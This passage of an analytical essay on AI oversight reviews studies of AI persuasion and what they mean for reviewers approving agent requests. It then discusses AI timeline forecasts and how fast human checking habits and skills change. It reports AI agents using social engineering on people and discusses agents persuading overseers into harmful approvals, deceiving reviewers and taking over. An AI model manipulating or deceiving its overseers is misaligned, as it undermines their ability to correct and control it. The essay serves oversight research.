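An overseer who relies on what AI tells her could also be open to persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations, most of them about British policy. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, could prepare in advance and earned bonuses for success. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 percentage points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment about donating part of a £1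 bonus to charity, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7.

AI's advantage seems to come mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and it made little difference whether the claims were true. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

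This gives some support to the capability objection, because people who were paying attention still couldn't tell good evidence from bad. It also suggests an easy precaution, which is to limit an agent to 50 words when it justifies a request and give the reviewer time to check them. That might remove much of the agent's advantage. None of these experiments tested whether AI could persuade a trained reviewer to approve a harmful action, so this is an inference from arguments about politics and charity.

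Covert persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to have such a conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in experiments has carried over to the real world.

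Unlike voters, overseers read the agent's case as part of their job, and its effect needs to last only until they click "approve". When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline matters a great deal for an election, but not for an irreversible action that an overseer approved the same day. The eight-week study is better evidence about slow influence on beliefs, which it suggests is weak when the subject comes up only occasionally.

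Warning overseers that an AI will try to persuade them may not protect them much. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested how conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and found no clear difference in the effect when people knew that the AI would try to change their minds. Their belief still fell by about 9 points. The effect depended on evidence and counterarguments, so people may have had good reason to change their minds.

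People may also argue less with a machine. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), everyone debated a language model, but some thought their partner was human. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they thought an AI's position was fixed and saw no point in arguing. The topics were harmless, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. If reviewers treat agents the same way, they will ask fewer of the questions that could expose a bad plan. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents from Anthropic used social engineering (manipulating people) in a July 2026 incident, so the problem is no longer limited to experiments.

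### How soon might AI outmatch people?

How long people have before AI outmatches them partly determines which changes in behaviour matter. The AI Futures Project, which published "AI 2027", shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

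Their main reason is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large speed-up from AI below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. One of their methods gives February 2027 for the superhuman researcher, while another, based on how much faster staff say AI makes them, gives mid-2028.

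The group's earlier forecasts show how unstable such dates are. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measured progress was only about 65% as fast as their scenario had assumed. At that pace, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would have come between late 2027 and mid-2029. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported timelines only slightly shorter than before.

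Other forecasters mostly expect it to take longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that Paul Christiano, who wrote *What failure looks like*, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades.

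A superhuman AI researcher might not be able to defeat its overseers. It might do better research than any person and still be unable to leave an isolated computer. But a less capable system could deceive people who had stopped checking its work, so overseers could lose control earlier than these dates suggest.

### Which changes have time to matter?

Checking habits can shift within a session or over a few months, and skill over months to years. Changes to training pipelines take longer to have an effect. A company that hires no graduates this year will still have its experienced staff next year, but in ten years it will lack the experience those graduates would have gained by then.

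A simple formula shows how these speeds compare with the forecasts. If a change in behaviour starts quickly and then levels off,

share of the change completed after t years = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the time it takes to complete about 63% of the change. Suppose τ is three months for checking habits, two years for skill and ten years for training pipelines. These values are only illustrative, especially the one for skill, since the best evidence about experienced doctors is inconclusive.

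| Time until AI outmatches its overseers | Checking habits | Skill | Training pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (end of 2027) | 98% | 39% | 10% |
| 4 years (end of 2030) | 100% | 86% | 33% |
| 15 years (end of 2041) | 100% | 100% | 78% |

If the AI Futures Project is right, a forecaster can almost ignore training pipelines and should look mainly at checking habits, especially at the few companies that could build such a system, and at whether people there still stop a project when something looks wrong. Skill would matter mostly where people never acquired it, such as among staff who have only used AI to write code in an unfamiliar language. That skill gap can appear even in a short experiment.

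If AI takes until 2030 to outmatch its overseers, the loss of human skill becomes a serious part of the forecast. Companies would also start to run short of experienced reviewers because they had not hired enough beginners. If it takes fifteen years or more, dependence on AI could matter more than how closely people pay attention. By then, people might notice that something was wrong and know what to do, but be unable to run a hospital or a tax office without AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly about this kind of future.

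Helpful changes also happen at different speeds. OpenAI paused its training within weeks of finding a problem and introduced new controls within months, so companies' own rules can make a difference even on the shortest timeline. The European Union's postponed duties on human oversight would come too late to affect how people supervise the first superhuman AI researcher if the fastest forecasts are right, but would have several years to work if the slower ones are.

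The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they depend on what people do. A three-year pause starting at the end of 2027 would give laws time to take effect and researchers time to work on alignment. But if people kept using existing AI in the same way during the pause, the loss of skill shown in the table would grow from 39% to 86% of its eventual size. The pause would help oversight more if companies also used it to have their staff practise those skills again.
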